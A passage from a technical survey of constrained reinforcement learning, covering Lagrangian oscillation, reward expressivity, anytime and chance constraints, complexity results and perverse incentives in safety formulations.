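Knowing the exact price does not help, because at 44.4 the agent is indifferent between the routes. Every mixture of routes then maximises the Lagrangian, including always taking A. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that the right price is enough the "scalarization fallacy". The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a deterministic optimal policy. If only a randomised policy is optimal for the CMDP, that deterministic policy solves the penalised problem but not the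 CMDP. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move with probability 1/3, every strategy breaks even, but only the uniform strategy still breaks even if the opponent adapts.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same failure in a simple monitoring task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From a site it can stay or return to base, and from the base it has to go to one of the sites. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal. If the robot instead earns 1 for each step at the base and a bonus for each step at a site, it spends half its time at the base when both bonuses are below 1, which leaves too little for the two sites. If the larger bonus is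 above 1, the robot stays at that site forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward.

Szepesvári argues that updating the policy quickly and the price slowly, as most two-speed algorithms do, makes the oscillation worse. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, only the slowly updated quantity converged, so he recommends updating the policy more slowly than the price. He had not seen a complete proof that this works, and convergence was slow even in his small example.

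### Ways to obtain a usable policy

In each cycle in the table, the agent takes route A in four of the nine rounds, which is the optimal share, so one remedy is to average the policies from all rounds. The designer can average their occupation measures, or store the policies and draw one at random before each run. After 99 rounds, the average policy causes harm with probability 0.0545. This is slightly over the limit because of the early rounds at low prices, and the excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. When the policies are neural networks, averaging their weights does not average their behaviour, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider storing all the networks impractical.

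Regularisation instead adds a term to the Lagrangian that makes its maximiser unique. In the two-route example, adding the entropy of the agent's choice, $-x\ln x-(1-x)\ln(1-x)$, to the objective rewards randomisation, so the probability of taking A falls smoothly as the price rises. At a price of about 46.9 that probability is 4/9, so a fixed price does select the right mixture. In larger problems the extra term usually changes which policy is best, and Grontas and colleagues point out that ensuring the new solution is close to the original takes work.

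Their method avoids this bias when the model is known. Each round, it solves an MDP with a penalty for moving away from a reference point, then projects the result onto the set of occupation measures that satisfy the constraints. The reference point also moves each round, so the penalty does not distort the final answer. The latest policy converges without averaging, and the method can detect when no feasible policy exists.

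Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the switching part of the policy. They add the price to the state, train one policy to act well at every price, and keep updating the price while the agent operates. The price then records how far the agent has gone over budget. They proved that the long-run average cost of a run stays within budget with probability one, and that the average reward differs from the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size of the price updates. The proof assumes the Slater condition, bounded rewards and unbiased cost measurements.

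In a test with four regions that needed 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the agent can exceed the budget for a while. An ordinary primal-dual method also switches between policies, but it has to relearn the policy each time a price changes. On the monitoring task it took roughly 8,000 rounds to respond when a price crossed the threshold, which allowed larger temporary violations.

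*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a running total of the constraint, rather than the price, to the state. It adjusts each reward by the change in a function of that total. Over a run, these adjustments cancel except for the function's first and last values. Each adjustment is also bounded, which the proof of the algorithm's performance requires.

### Can one reward function express safety?

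These failures bear on Sutton's reward hypothesis. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked when a reward that depends only on the current transition can single out a chosen set of deterministic policies. Suppose an agent passes through two states and is allowed to take a risky action in either state but not in both. If a reward makes all three of the acceptable policies optimal, the risky action is optimal in each state, so the fourth policy, which takes it in both, is optimal too.

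Abel and colleagues show that a weaker demand can be met in this case. A penalty on the risky action ranks every acceptable policy above the unacceptable one, although an agent that maximises this reward never takes the risk it is allowed. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. In nearly every setting they tried in small random environments, some of the sets of policies they sampled had no suitable reward.

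Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including randomised ones, because learning algorithms rarely find the exact optimum in complex environments. They prove that if a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives, so can a fixed weighted sum of those objectives. The CMDP ranking puts every feasible policy above every infeasible one, then orders feasible policies by higher reward and infeasible policies by lower cost. No single reward reproduces this ranking, except in degenerate cases such as when every policy is feasible. In the two-route problem, a policy's place in the CMDP ranking rises as $x$ increases to 4/9 and then drops, but the expected value of any single reward is a straight line in $x$, so it cannot rise and then fall.

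Both results depend on what inputs a reward function can use and what form it can take. Bowling and colleagues point out that Abel's restrictions apply to rewards defined on the environment's states. A reward that depended on history could penalise only the second risky action. Skalse and Abate note that every stationary deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, but a designer would generally have to know the safe policy before writing that reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that several reward signals together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies.

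Strong duality is the best defence of using a single reward. Paternain and colleagues argue that the penalised and constrained problems are equivalent, because varying the penalty weight traces the same best trade-offs between reward and cost as varying the cost budget. The same four researchers qualified this in their 2021 paper. At the right weight, every optimal policy for the constrained problem maximises the penalised reward, but other policies that maximise it may violate the constraint. Solving the penalised problem at that weight therefore gives the optimal value but may not give an optimal policy.

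For a finite CMDP with one budget, a designer can accept a small loss and set the price just above $\lambda^*$. The penalised problem then has a feasible deterministic solution, whose reward falls short of the constrained optimum by $\lambda^*$ times the unused budget. In the two-route problem, this solution is to always take B, with a loss of $44.4 \times 0.04$, or 1.78. But the right price depends on the problem's rewards and probabilities. If route A's reward rose from 10 to 11, the break-even price would rise to 55.6, and an agent with a fixed price of 45 would switch to taking A on every trip, at twice the permitted risk.

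## Constraints on every run, after every history, and without randomisation

A limit on expected cost allows some runs to exceed the limit if others stay below it. McMahan and Zhu (2024) point out in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a car cannot run on expected fuel. Suppose a drone with 10 units of battery charge flies past three jobs in a fixed order and can do or skip each one. The first job uses 6 units and earns 9, and the other two each use 5 units and earn 7. If the designer limits expected use to 10 units, one optimal policy does the first job every time, the second with probability 0.8 and the third never, for an average reward of 14.6. On four flights in five, this policy needs 11 units, more than the battery holds. The remaining flights need only 6, which brings the average down to 10.

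Another problem, which Gan and Mandal (2026) point out in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, is that low costs early in a run can offset high costs later, so the agent may enter a state from which the expected future harm is far above the limit. Suppose a robot enters a crowded corridor on 5 per cent of its runs and is harmless everywhere else. A limit of 0.01 on the overall probability of a collision allows a probability of 0.2 once the robot is in the corridor.

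The designer can apply the budget to every run, or limit the expected future cost at every point in a run. Some designers also want a policy that never randomises. The linear program for expected cost doesn't handle any of these requirements, and most of them make the exact optimum NP-hard to compute.

### Forbidding randomisation

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, objects to randomised policies with the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies are easier to predict and easier for other agents to coordinate with.

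Forbidding randomisation can also reduce the reward a lot. In the two-route problem, it cuts the reward from 7.78 to 6. The loss may be smaller in longer problems, where a deterministic policy with memory can use chance events in the world instead of a coin toss.

Finding the best deterministic policy is much harder than finding the best randomised one. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that the deterministic problem is NP-hard because it includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem as a special case. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a network of cities and roads allows a round trip that visits every city exactly once.

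To see the connection, treat each city as a state and each road as an action, and let both the reward and the cost be 1 whenever the agent is in the starting city. A stationary deterministic policy either never returns to the start or goes round the same loop forever. A loop of $k$ steps gives a discounted total of

$$1+\gamma^k+\gamma^{2k}+\dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

With four cities and a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 5.26 for a loop of two cities, 3.69 for three and 2.91 for all four. An agent that never returns gets 1. If the budget equals the total for four cities, a stationary deterministic policy can use all of it only by visiting every city in turn, so one can tell from the best reward within the budget whether such a round trip exists. A randomised policy could reach the same total by mixing a short loop with a route that never returns, so one could not tell from its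 reward whether a round trip exists. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes and Hamiltonian cycles* (1997), the conference version of Feinberg's paper, remarks that a minor modification of the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that finding the deterministic policy with the highest reward within a budget is hard with a single cost, both for endless runs and for runs of fixed length. The difficulty comes from the reward, since a deterministic policy with the lowest cost is easy to find. With two or more costs, even finding a deterministic policy that stays within every budget is NP-hard.

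Ruling out randomisation can also stop an agent from reducing its cost by delaying a required task. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, consider an agent that must maximise its probability of reaching a target and, subject to that, minimise its expected discounted cost. In their example, the agent can wait at no cost or move to the target at a cost of 1. If it moves with probability $p>0$ at each step, it eventually reaches the target with probability one, at an expected cost of $p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $p=0.01$, the cost is 0.092, against 1 for moving at once. Reducing $p$ always lowers the cost, but at $p=0$ the agent never arrives, so no optimal policy exists. A stationary deterministic policy has to move immediately or never. However, Savas and colleagues proved that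 deciding whether a policy of this kind can meet a given cost threshold is NP-complete in general.

### A budget for every run

Over a run of $H$ steps with costs $c_1,\dots,c_H$ and a budget $d$, an almost-sure constraint requires

$$\Pr\left(\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t \le d\right) = 1,$$

and an anytime constraint requires

$$\Pr\left(\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le d \ \text{ for every } k \le H\right) = 1.$$

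If costs are never negative, the running total is highest at the end and the two constraints are equivalent. They differ when the agent can recover costs, for example by refuelling. Suppose a car with a 50-litre tank needs 60 litres to reach a filling station and takes on 40 litres there. Its final total is 20 litres, which satisfies the almost-sure constraint, but the car runs dry on the way, which violates the anytime constraint.

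Under either constraint, the agent gains nothing from randomising. If a randomised policy stays within budget on every run, every action it might draw is safe, so the agent can always take the most rewarding of them. McMahan and Zhu use this argument to turn any feasible randomised policy into a deterministic one that earns at least as much.

The agent does need to keep track of its past costs. Suppose the drone has one unit of charge left, and there is a 50% chance of a headwind on the first leg of its flight. The first leg uses the unit if there is a headwind and no charge otherwise. On the second leg, the drone can do a job that uses one unit and earns 100. If its policy doesn't depend on past costs, it must always skip the job, because it might run out of charge. With a record of those costs, it can do the job whenever there was no headwind, and earn 50 on average. McMahan and Zhu proved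 that policies without such a record can be arbitrarily far from optimal, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

With the three jobs, the drone should skip the first and do the other two, which uses exactly 10 units and earns 14. No price per unit of charge leads to this choice, because the drone would skip the first job only at a price of at least 1.5 but would do the others only at a price of at most 1.4. The optimal reward is also discontinuous in the budget. With 9.99 units the drone can do only one job and earns at most 9, so designers have to know the costs and the budget very accurately. Under a limit on expected use, the same reduction lowers the best reward only from 14.6 to 14.586.

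The drone's task is an instance of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. McMahan and Zhu used this correspondence to prove that optimising under an anytime constraint is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions and known whole-number costs and rewards.

With two anytime constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, because the second constraint can demand a minimum reward. Suppose the drone has an account that starts at zero, each job adds its reward to the account, and a fee of 14 is due at the end of the flight. If the second constraint forbids debt, the drone must earn at least 14. A feasible policy then exists only if the drone can earn 14 with 10 units of battery charge, which is a knapsack problem. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a feasible policy with even roughly the best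 reward.

### Adding the running total to the state

The standard exact method adds the accumulated cost to the state, so the agent chooses its action based on the pair $(s,\bar c)$. McMahan and Zhu build these pairs forwards from the start. From each pair they allow only actions that cannot take the total above the budget, whatever the random cost turns out to be, and record the pairs that can follow. The result is an unconstrained MDP. Solving it backwards from the end excludes actions that are safe now but can lead to a pair with no safe action.

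The running time is proportional to the largest number of different totals that can occur at any one step. For the drone, there are at most four (0, 5, 6 and 10). If costs are non-negative whole numbers, there are at most $d+1$, so the method runs in pseudo-polynomial time. But if every combination of jobs uses a different amount of charge, 15 jobs can produce $2^{15}$, or 32,768, totals. The exact method took about a minute on a test problem of that length.

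McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$ to reduce the number of possible cost totals. The agent then underestimates its total by at most $\varepsilon$ over a run. Its policy earns at least the true optimum and never exceeds the budget by more than $\varepsilon$. The running time is polynomial if no cost is too large, but it grows exponentially with the number of constraints.

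If the budget is a physical limit, the designer can run the same algorithm with a budget of $d-\varepsilon$. The policy then never exceeds $d$, but its reward is only guaranteed to reach the optimum for the smaller budget. For the drone with 10 units, lowering the budget by 0.01 reduces the guaranteed reward from 14 to 9.

McMahan and Zhu tested both versions on random knapsack problems with up to 50 steps, allowing an overrun of 10 per cent. Even in the worst of ten trials at each length, the safe version earned almost as much reward as the version that allows an overrun. In a separate timing test with 100 steps, the version that allows an overrun took two seconds. But random problems are often much easier than the hardest ones, so these results are weak evidence about problems like the drone's, where the budget only just covers the best choice.

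### Keeping the budget and giving up a little reward

With a single constraint, the designer can avoid the overrun. McMahan found an algorithm that keeps the budget exactly and earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best deterministic policy. It covers expected-cost, almost-sure and anytime constraints. The main idea is to exchange the roles of reward and cost, because rounding a reward cannot break the budget. The algorithm works as follows:

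1. Replace the original problem with a covering problem, which asks for the lowest cost at which the agent can earn a given reward. The highest reward whose lowest cost is within budget is the answer to the original problem.
2. Add a value demand $v$ to the state. An agent at $(s,v)$ has to earn at least $v$ in expectation from that point on.
3. At each step, let the agent choose an action $a$ and a demand $v_{s'}$ for every possible next state, subject to $r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ge v$. The agent then moves to some state $s'$ and takes on the demand it chose for that state.
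4. Round the demands down to multiples of $\varepsilon/(H(S+1)+1)$, where $S$ is the number of states.
5. Find the lowest cost for each pair $(s,v)$, working backwards from the final step.

The drone needs at least 10 units to meet a demand of 14. If it skips the first job, it must earn all 14 from the other two, which takes 10 units. If it does the first job, it must still earn 5, which takes one more job and brings the total to 11. The next higher reward it could earn is 16, which takes 11 units, so 14 is the most it can earn within the budget.

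When transitions are random, the third step must also choose how much reward to demand in each next state. If two next states are equally likely and the agent still needs 10, it can demand 10 in both, or 20 in one and nothing in the other. Finding the lowest-cost combination is as hard as the knapsack problem. McMahan solves this approximately by considering the next states one at a time and rounding the reward secured so far. Rounding errors therefore build up over both steps and states, which is why $H$ and $S$ both appear in the rounding unit. The algorithm always rounds down, which makes the demands easier to meet, so the policy's cost never exceeds that of the exact solution.

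This method is an FPTAS if the largest reward is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. A variant for non-negative rewards rounds to powers of a fixed ratio and comes within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. McMahan's result settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years, but its practical value is unclear. The time bound for the first version is proportional to

$$\frac{H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3},$$

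where $A$ is the number of actions and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. For 100 steps, 1,000 states, 10 actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\varepsilon = 1$, this comes to $10^{30}$. McMahan describes a way to speed the method up and leaves open how much faster an FPTAS could be. The policy also has memory, since the agent has to carry its current demand from step to step.

### What a small overrun buys

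The 2024 algorithm cannot handle two constraints, because even finding a feasible policy is then NP-hard. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives an algorithm that avoids this obstacle by allowing small violations. It finds a policy that earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds each budget by at most $\varepsilon$, or correctly reports that no policy satisfies the constraints.

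This time the agent carries an artificial budget $b$ instead of a value demand. For an expected cost, it chooses an action and a budget $b_{s'}$ for each next state such that

$$c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b.$$

For an almost-sure constraint, the largest $b_{s'}$ among the possible next states replaces the average. Allocating these budgets is again a knapsack problem. McMahan goes through the next states one at a time, rounding the partial costs, and slightly relaxes the comparison with $b$ so that rounding never excludes a policy that meets the true budget.

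The overrun can increase the reward substantially. For a drone with a budget of 9.99 units, an extra 0.01 raises the best reward from 9 to 14. Allowing an overrun also lets the designer combine different types of constraint. McMahan's lay summary of the paper describes a vehicle with an anytime limit on fuel, a limit on expected carbon dioxide emissions and a chance constraint on wear. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of such constraints, but its running time grows exponentially with that number.

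McMahan shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid the overrun in the worst case. Whether an overrun is acceptable depends on what the budget represents. Exceeding an emissions target by 0.01 may not matter, but a drone that runs out of charge just before landing will crash. If the limit is physical, the designer has to set the budget below the true capacity, which may reduce the reward or leave no policy that satisfies the budget.

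### A limit after every history

Anytime constraints limit the cost accumulated so far. The subprocess constraints of Gan and Mandal instead limit the expected cost still to come. After every history $h$ that the policy can produce, ending in state $s_t$, they require

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}c(s_k,a_k)\;\middle|\; h\right]\le\theta(s_t),$$

where $\theta(s)$ is a threshold for each state. The designer could, for instance, allow the robot in the crowded corridor no more risk than it has anywhere else. Rare situations get the same protection as common ones, unlike under a limit on the overall average. Separate thresholds are useful because some states may carry a high expected cost whatever the agent does, as in Haviv's example, and a single low threshold would then leave no feasible policy.

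Stationary policies, which are sufficient for an ordinary CMDP, can perform badly here. In Gan and Mandal's example, the agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and moves to $s_3$ in either case. At $s_3$ it can take a safe action, with no reward or cost, or a risky action, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The threshold on expected future cost is 0 at $s_1$ and 1 at the other two states. A stationary policy behaves the same way at $s_3$ wherever the agent started. If it ever takes the risky action, it breaks the constraint at $s_1$, so it must always take the safe action and earns 0. A policy with memory takes the risky action only when the agent started in $s_2$, and earns $\gamma/2$.

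Finding the best stationary policy is also NP-hard, even approximately and even if the policy may violate the thresholds slightly. Gan and Mandal prove this using 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. A clause is satisfied if at least one of its three conditions holds, such as "$x$ is true" or "$y$ is false". In the corresponding MDP, the agent starts at a random clause, picks one of its conditions and moves to a state for that variable, where one action means true and another means false. The rewards and thresholds ensure that the agent earns the full reward only if its action matches the condition. A stationary policy has to treat $x$ the same way whichever clause the agent came from, so its actions form one consistent assignment. With memory, the agent can treat $x$ as true for one clause and false for another, so it can earn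 the full reward without finding a consistent assignment.

Gan and Mandal compute near-optimal policies with memory by *value-set iteration*. For each state, the algorithm keeps a set of pairs of expected future reward and cost. The set starts with every pair in the range that discounted totals can reach. Each round keeps only the pairs that the agent can obtain, without exceeding the threshold, by choosing an action, possibly at random, and continuing with pairs from the next states' sets. The sets shrink towards the pairs that feasible policies can achieve. In the example, only (0, 0) remains at $s_1$, while $s_2$ keeps every pair on the line from (0, 0) to $(\gamma,\gamma)$.

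At each step, the agent uses a pair of target numbers to compute probabilities for its actions and a new target pair for each possible next state. The current pair summarises everything the agent needs from the past, so the policy doesn't have to list an action for each of the exponentially many histories.

The exact sets can become very complicated, so the practical algorithm rounds them outwards to a grid. For a fixed discount factor, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The resulting policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and exceeds each threshold by at most $\delta$. The grid can still be very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=2$, it has about 400 million points per state. Its size also grows exponentially with the number of cost functions. Gan and Mandal's implementation searches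 for the corners of each set instead of checking every point. In their reported example, with 4 states and 5 actions, it converged in 37 rounds.

Subprocess constraints do not limit the total harm in a run, because past harm does not reduce what the agent may do next. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that causes one unit of harm with probability 0.01 at each step has an expected discounted future harm of 1, however much harm it has already caused. A threshold of 1 permits this indefinitely, and over 1,000 steps the agent causes 10 units of harm on average. An anytime budget of 1 would require it to stop taking risks after the first unit.

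The results differ as follows in the policies they allow and the difficulty of the problem:

| Constraint | Policies allowed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One limit on expected cost | Randomised | Polynomial time, by linear programming |
| One limit on expected cost | Deterministic | NP-hard to optimise (Feinberg); FPTAS if the policy may have memory (McMahan, 2024) |
| Several limits on expected cost | Deterministic | NP-hard to find a feasible policy; polynomial time with a small overrun, for a fixed number of limits (McMahan, 2025) |
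| One almost-sure or anytime limit | Any | NP-hard to optimise (McMahan and Zhu); FPTAS that keeps the budget (McMahan, 2024) |
| Several almost-sure or anytime limits | Any | NP-hard to find a feasible policy; polynomial time with a small overrun, for a fixed number of limits and moderate costs (McMahan and Zhu) |
| Highest probability of reaching a target, with a limit on discounted cost | Stationary deterministic | NP-complete (Savas and colleagues) |
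| Subprocess limits | Stationary | NP-hard even to approximate (Gan and Mandal) |
| Subprocess limits with one cost function | Randomised, with memory | Polynomial time for a fixed discount factor, with small errors in reward and cost (Gan and Mandal) |

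## Limiting the probability of harm

Researchers use the term *chance constraint* for two problems of very different difficulty. A *joint* chance constraint covers all the steps of a run together and limits the probability that the agent ever enters a set $U$ of unsafe states:

$$\Pr\big(s_t \in U \ \text{ for some } t \le H\big) \le \delta.$$

A *cumulative* chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds the budget:

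$$\Pr\left(\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t > d\right) \le \delta.$$

Exact planning in a finite MDP takes polynomial time under a joint constraint but is NP-hard under a cumulative one. This is because a joint constraint only requires the agent to remember whether it has been unsafe so far, while a cumulative constraint requires it to remember its total cost, which can take a huge number of values.

### One bit of memory

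A joint constraint is a limit on expected cost in which only the first unsafe step of a run counts. The current state may not show whether a step is the first, because a robot can enter a restricted area and leave it again. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, therefore add a binary flag $b_t$ to the state. The flag starts at 1 if the starting state is safe, and changes by the rule

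$$b_{t+1} = \begin{cases} b_t & \text{if } s_{t+1} \notin U,\\ 0 & \text{if } s_{t+1} \in U.\end{cases}$$

Once the flag is 0, it stays 0. Its expected value at the end of the run is the probability that the whole run was safe, so the constraint becomes $\mathbb{E}[b_H] \ge 1-\delta$. This constrains an expectation in an MDP with twice as many states as the original.

The agent in these papers minimises its use of a resource, such as energy, instead of maximising a reward. With a fixed penalty for each unsafe run, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy that depends on the state, the time and the flag is optimal. Each deterministic policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected resource use and its probability of safety. By choosing between two policies at random before the run, the agent can reach any point on the line between them. The best trade-offs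 lie on the edge of the region that these lines enclose. Every point on that edge lies between two deterministic policies, so an optimal policy mixes at most two. If the policy that uses less of the resource is safe with probability 0.85, the other is safe with probability 0.95, and the designer requires 0.90, the agent chooses each with probability 0.5.

Schmid and colleagues find the two policies by bisection. They solve the MDP with a penalty for failure halfway between one that is too low and one that is too high, check the safety of the result and repeat, which halves the bound on the remaining loss each time. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces the bisection with two linear programs, which give an exact solution when the states and actions are finite in number. The paper also covers tasks in which the agent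 has to reach a target without entering an unsafe state. The flag then needs three values, for runs that have failed, are still under way or have succeeded.

Limiting the probability of several events separately requires a flag for each event, and $q$ flags have $2^q$ combinations. Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) proved in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a policy can reach each of several target sets with its own required probability. If the sets are nested, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

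### After safety is lost

Once the flag drops to 0, the run counts as unsafe whatever the agent does next, so the agent minimises its objective for the rest of the run without regard to safety. For example, a robot that has bumped into one person has no reason to avoid bumping into another.

In a fishery example from the 2023 paper, the manager wants to catch as much fish as possible over 100 periods, with at least a 0.75 probability that the stock never falls below 13 units. Once the stock falls below that level, it almost never recovers, and the optimal policy is to catch whatever remains.

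Schmid and colleagues concede that such policies "may be controversial for many applications". They consider the joint constraint suitable for tasks that the agent repeats many times, that restart after each run, and in which the constraint no longer matters once it has been violated. Gan and Mandal's subprocess constraints avoid this flaw because they still apply after harm has occurred.

### Failing on purpose

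The agent can also have a reason to give up safety in the first place, because failed runs often use few resources. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a single decision. The agent can do nothing, which uses no energy and puts it in an unsafe state, or use one unit of energy on an attempt that ends safely half the time. The designer requires the agent to end safely with a probability of at least 0.25.

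If the agent makes the attempt with probability $p$, it is safe with probability $p/2$ and uses $p$ units of energy on average. The only optimal policy, which meets the requirement with the least average energy, has $p = 1/2$ and is safe on exactly 25 per cent of runs. Always making the attempt would double both the probability of safety and the average energy use. A safe run uses one unit under either policy, so the optimal policy saves energy only by deliberately skipping the attempt on half of runs, which makes those runs unsafe.

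The 2026 paper argues that the battery use of a crashed drone is irrelevant and that the agent should minimise the expense of safe runs only. Just leaving out the expense of unsafe runs would create a new perverse incentive, since the agent could erase an expensive run from the accounts by making it unsafe. The paper's formulation therefore chooses a weight $w(h)$ between 0 and 1 for every possible run $h$, together with the policy:

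$$\min_{\pi,\,w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[w(h)\cdot \text{expense}(h)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[w(h)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{h \text{ is safe}\}\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Unsafe runs get a weight of zero because they add expense without helping to meet the requirement. Safe runs that are too expensive can also get a weight of zero, and the agent then gains nothing by making them unsafe.

In the example, always making the attempt is now optimal, with a weight of 1/2 on the safe runs. The old policy, with a weight of 1 on its safe runs, is also optimal, because the weighted expense is 0.25 for both. The reformulation no longer rewards failing, but it does not reward exceeding the required safety either. Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation to select the safest of the optimal policies. But as they define it, this step maximises the weighted probability of safety, which is 0.25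 for both policies here, so it cannot separate them. They found no measurable ambiguity of this kind in longer problems.

The new formulation also takes more computation because the state must include the agent's accumulated expense as well as the flag. In tests with a simulated robot moving in two dimensions, this gave a grid of 562,500 states, and solving for a single price took 80 to 110 seconds. In a continuous space, a grid also weakens the guarantee, because the true probability of safety can fall below the computed one by an amount proportional to the number of steps and the width of the cells. The designer has to raise the required probability by that amount.

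The robot had to reach a target within 15 steps with a probability of at least 0.6, while avoiding obstacles and keeping a penalty for movement low. Under the standard constraint, many failed runs stayed close to the start, and the average penalty for failed runs was below 1 in all four environments. Under the new formulation, runs failed mainly because the robot took risks near obstacles on its way to the target. In the environment where the change helped most, the average penalty for safe runs fell from 9.21 to 7.04, while the average over all runs rose slightly, from 5.85 to 5.93. In the simplest environment, the average for safe runs fell only from 16.38 to 16.23, and the average over all runs rose from 9.84 to 12.53. The standard constraint may therefore still be preferable when the penalty matters in failed runs as well as safe ones.

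### Counting every unsafe step

An older method avoids the flag by using the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

$$\Pr\big(s_t \in U \ \text{ for some } t \le H\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \Pr(s_t \in U).$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2015) limits this number instead of the probability. This is an ordinary limit on expected cost, and it is stricter than the joint constraint.

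The union bound is exact if the run ends at the first unsafe step, since no run can then contain more than one. It becomes very loose if the agent stays in an unsafe state. Suppose a robot has a 4 per cent chance of drifting into a restricted area at step 5 of a 20-step run, and then stays there until the end. The expected number of unsafe steps is $16 \times 0.04 = 0.64$, sixteen times the true probability of entering the area. With a limit of 0.05, the policy fails the union-bound test, and would pass only if the chance of drifting in were at most about 0.3 per cent. If the robot left after one step, the bound would equal the true 4 per cent.

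The bound can even rank policies in the wrong order. In a three-step example from the 2023 paper, one policy has a probability of 0.1 of becoming unsafe at the first step and then staying unsafe, so its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.3. Another has a probability of 0.2 of becoming unsafe at the last step, so its expected number is 0.2. If their expenses are equal, the method chooses the second policy, which is twice as likely to fail, however large the penalty on unsafe steps.

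Schmid and colleagues compared the union bound with the flag on a vehicle whose lowest-expense positions lay inside the unsafe region. For a required safety probability of 0.6, the average expense was 5,822 with the union bound and 4,122 with the flag. For a required probability of 0.1, the figures were 4,113 and 1,522. Part of the gap arises because the union bound overestimates each policy's risk. When they used the bound only to compute policies and then measured each policy's true safety, the expense for a required probability of 0.1 was 3,330. The gap shrinks as the required probability approaches 1, if complete safety is achievable.

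The union bound's one advantage is that it continues to penalise the agent after a failure. In another test by Schmid and colleagues, the union bound and the flag both had a safety of 0.9. The vehicle left the restricted area as fast as it could under the union bound, but drove on through it when the planner used the flag. The better behaviour after failure raised average expenses by about 4 per cent, from 7,260 to 7,580.

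Even so, a penalty for each unsafe step creates an incentive to fail late. No policy for the fishery met the union bound at the required safety of 0.75, so Schmid and colleagues adjusted the penalty until the true probability of staying safe was 0.75. The resulting policy protected the stock for most of the period, then crashed it near the end because few steps remained to be penalized. It caught 121.69 units on average, against 130.13 for the policy with the flag, which fished harder early on.

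Some designers limit the probability of being unsafe at each step separately, $\Pr(s_t \in U) \le \xi_t$. Wachi and colleagues' survey includes a more general version, which limits the expected cost at each step. Stage-wise limits are popular for tasks with no fixed end because, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, so no policy can satisfy a joint constraint over all steps.

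A stage-wise limit only loosely bounds the probability that a run is ever unsafe. If an agent is unsafe with probability 0.05 at each of 20 steps, its probability of ever being unsafe can be as low as 0.05, if the same runs are unsafe at every step, or as high as 1, if every run is unsafe at exactly one step. If the steps are independent, it is 0.64. The designer can guarantee a limit of 0.05 for the run by allowing 0.0025 at each step. This is stricter than the union bound requires, since that bound only needs the step probabilities to add up to at most 0.05, which would let the agent use the whole allowance at the one step where taking a risk is worthwhile.

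For a finite MDP with a known model, the flag makes these substitutes unnecessary. Schmid and colleagues report that their method was slightly faster than using the union bound, because the best policy after a failure does not depend on the penalty for failure and so has to be computed only once. Methods based on convex optimisation, which often use the union bound, scale better to continuous systems but work only for certain shapes of safe set and certain kinds of dynamics and noise.

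### The probability of exceeding a budget

Someone driving to the airport cares about catching the plane, not the average travel time. Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, use this example to motivate maximising the probability that a run's total reward reaches a target $V$. If the rewards are negative costs and the target is $-d$, this is the probability that the total cost stays within a budget of $d$.

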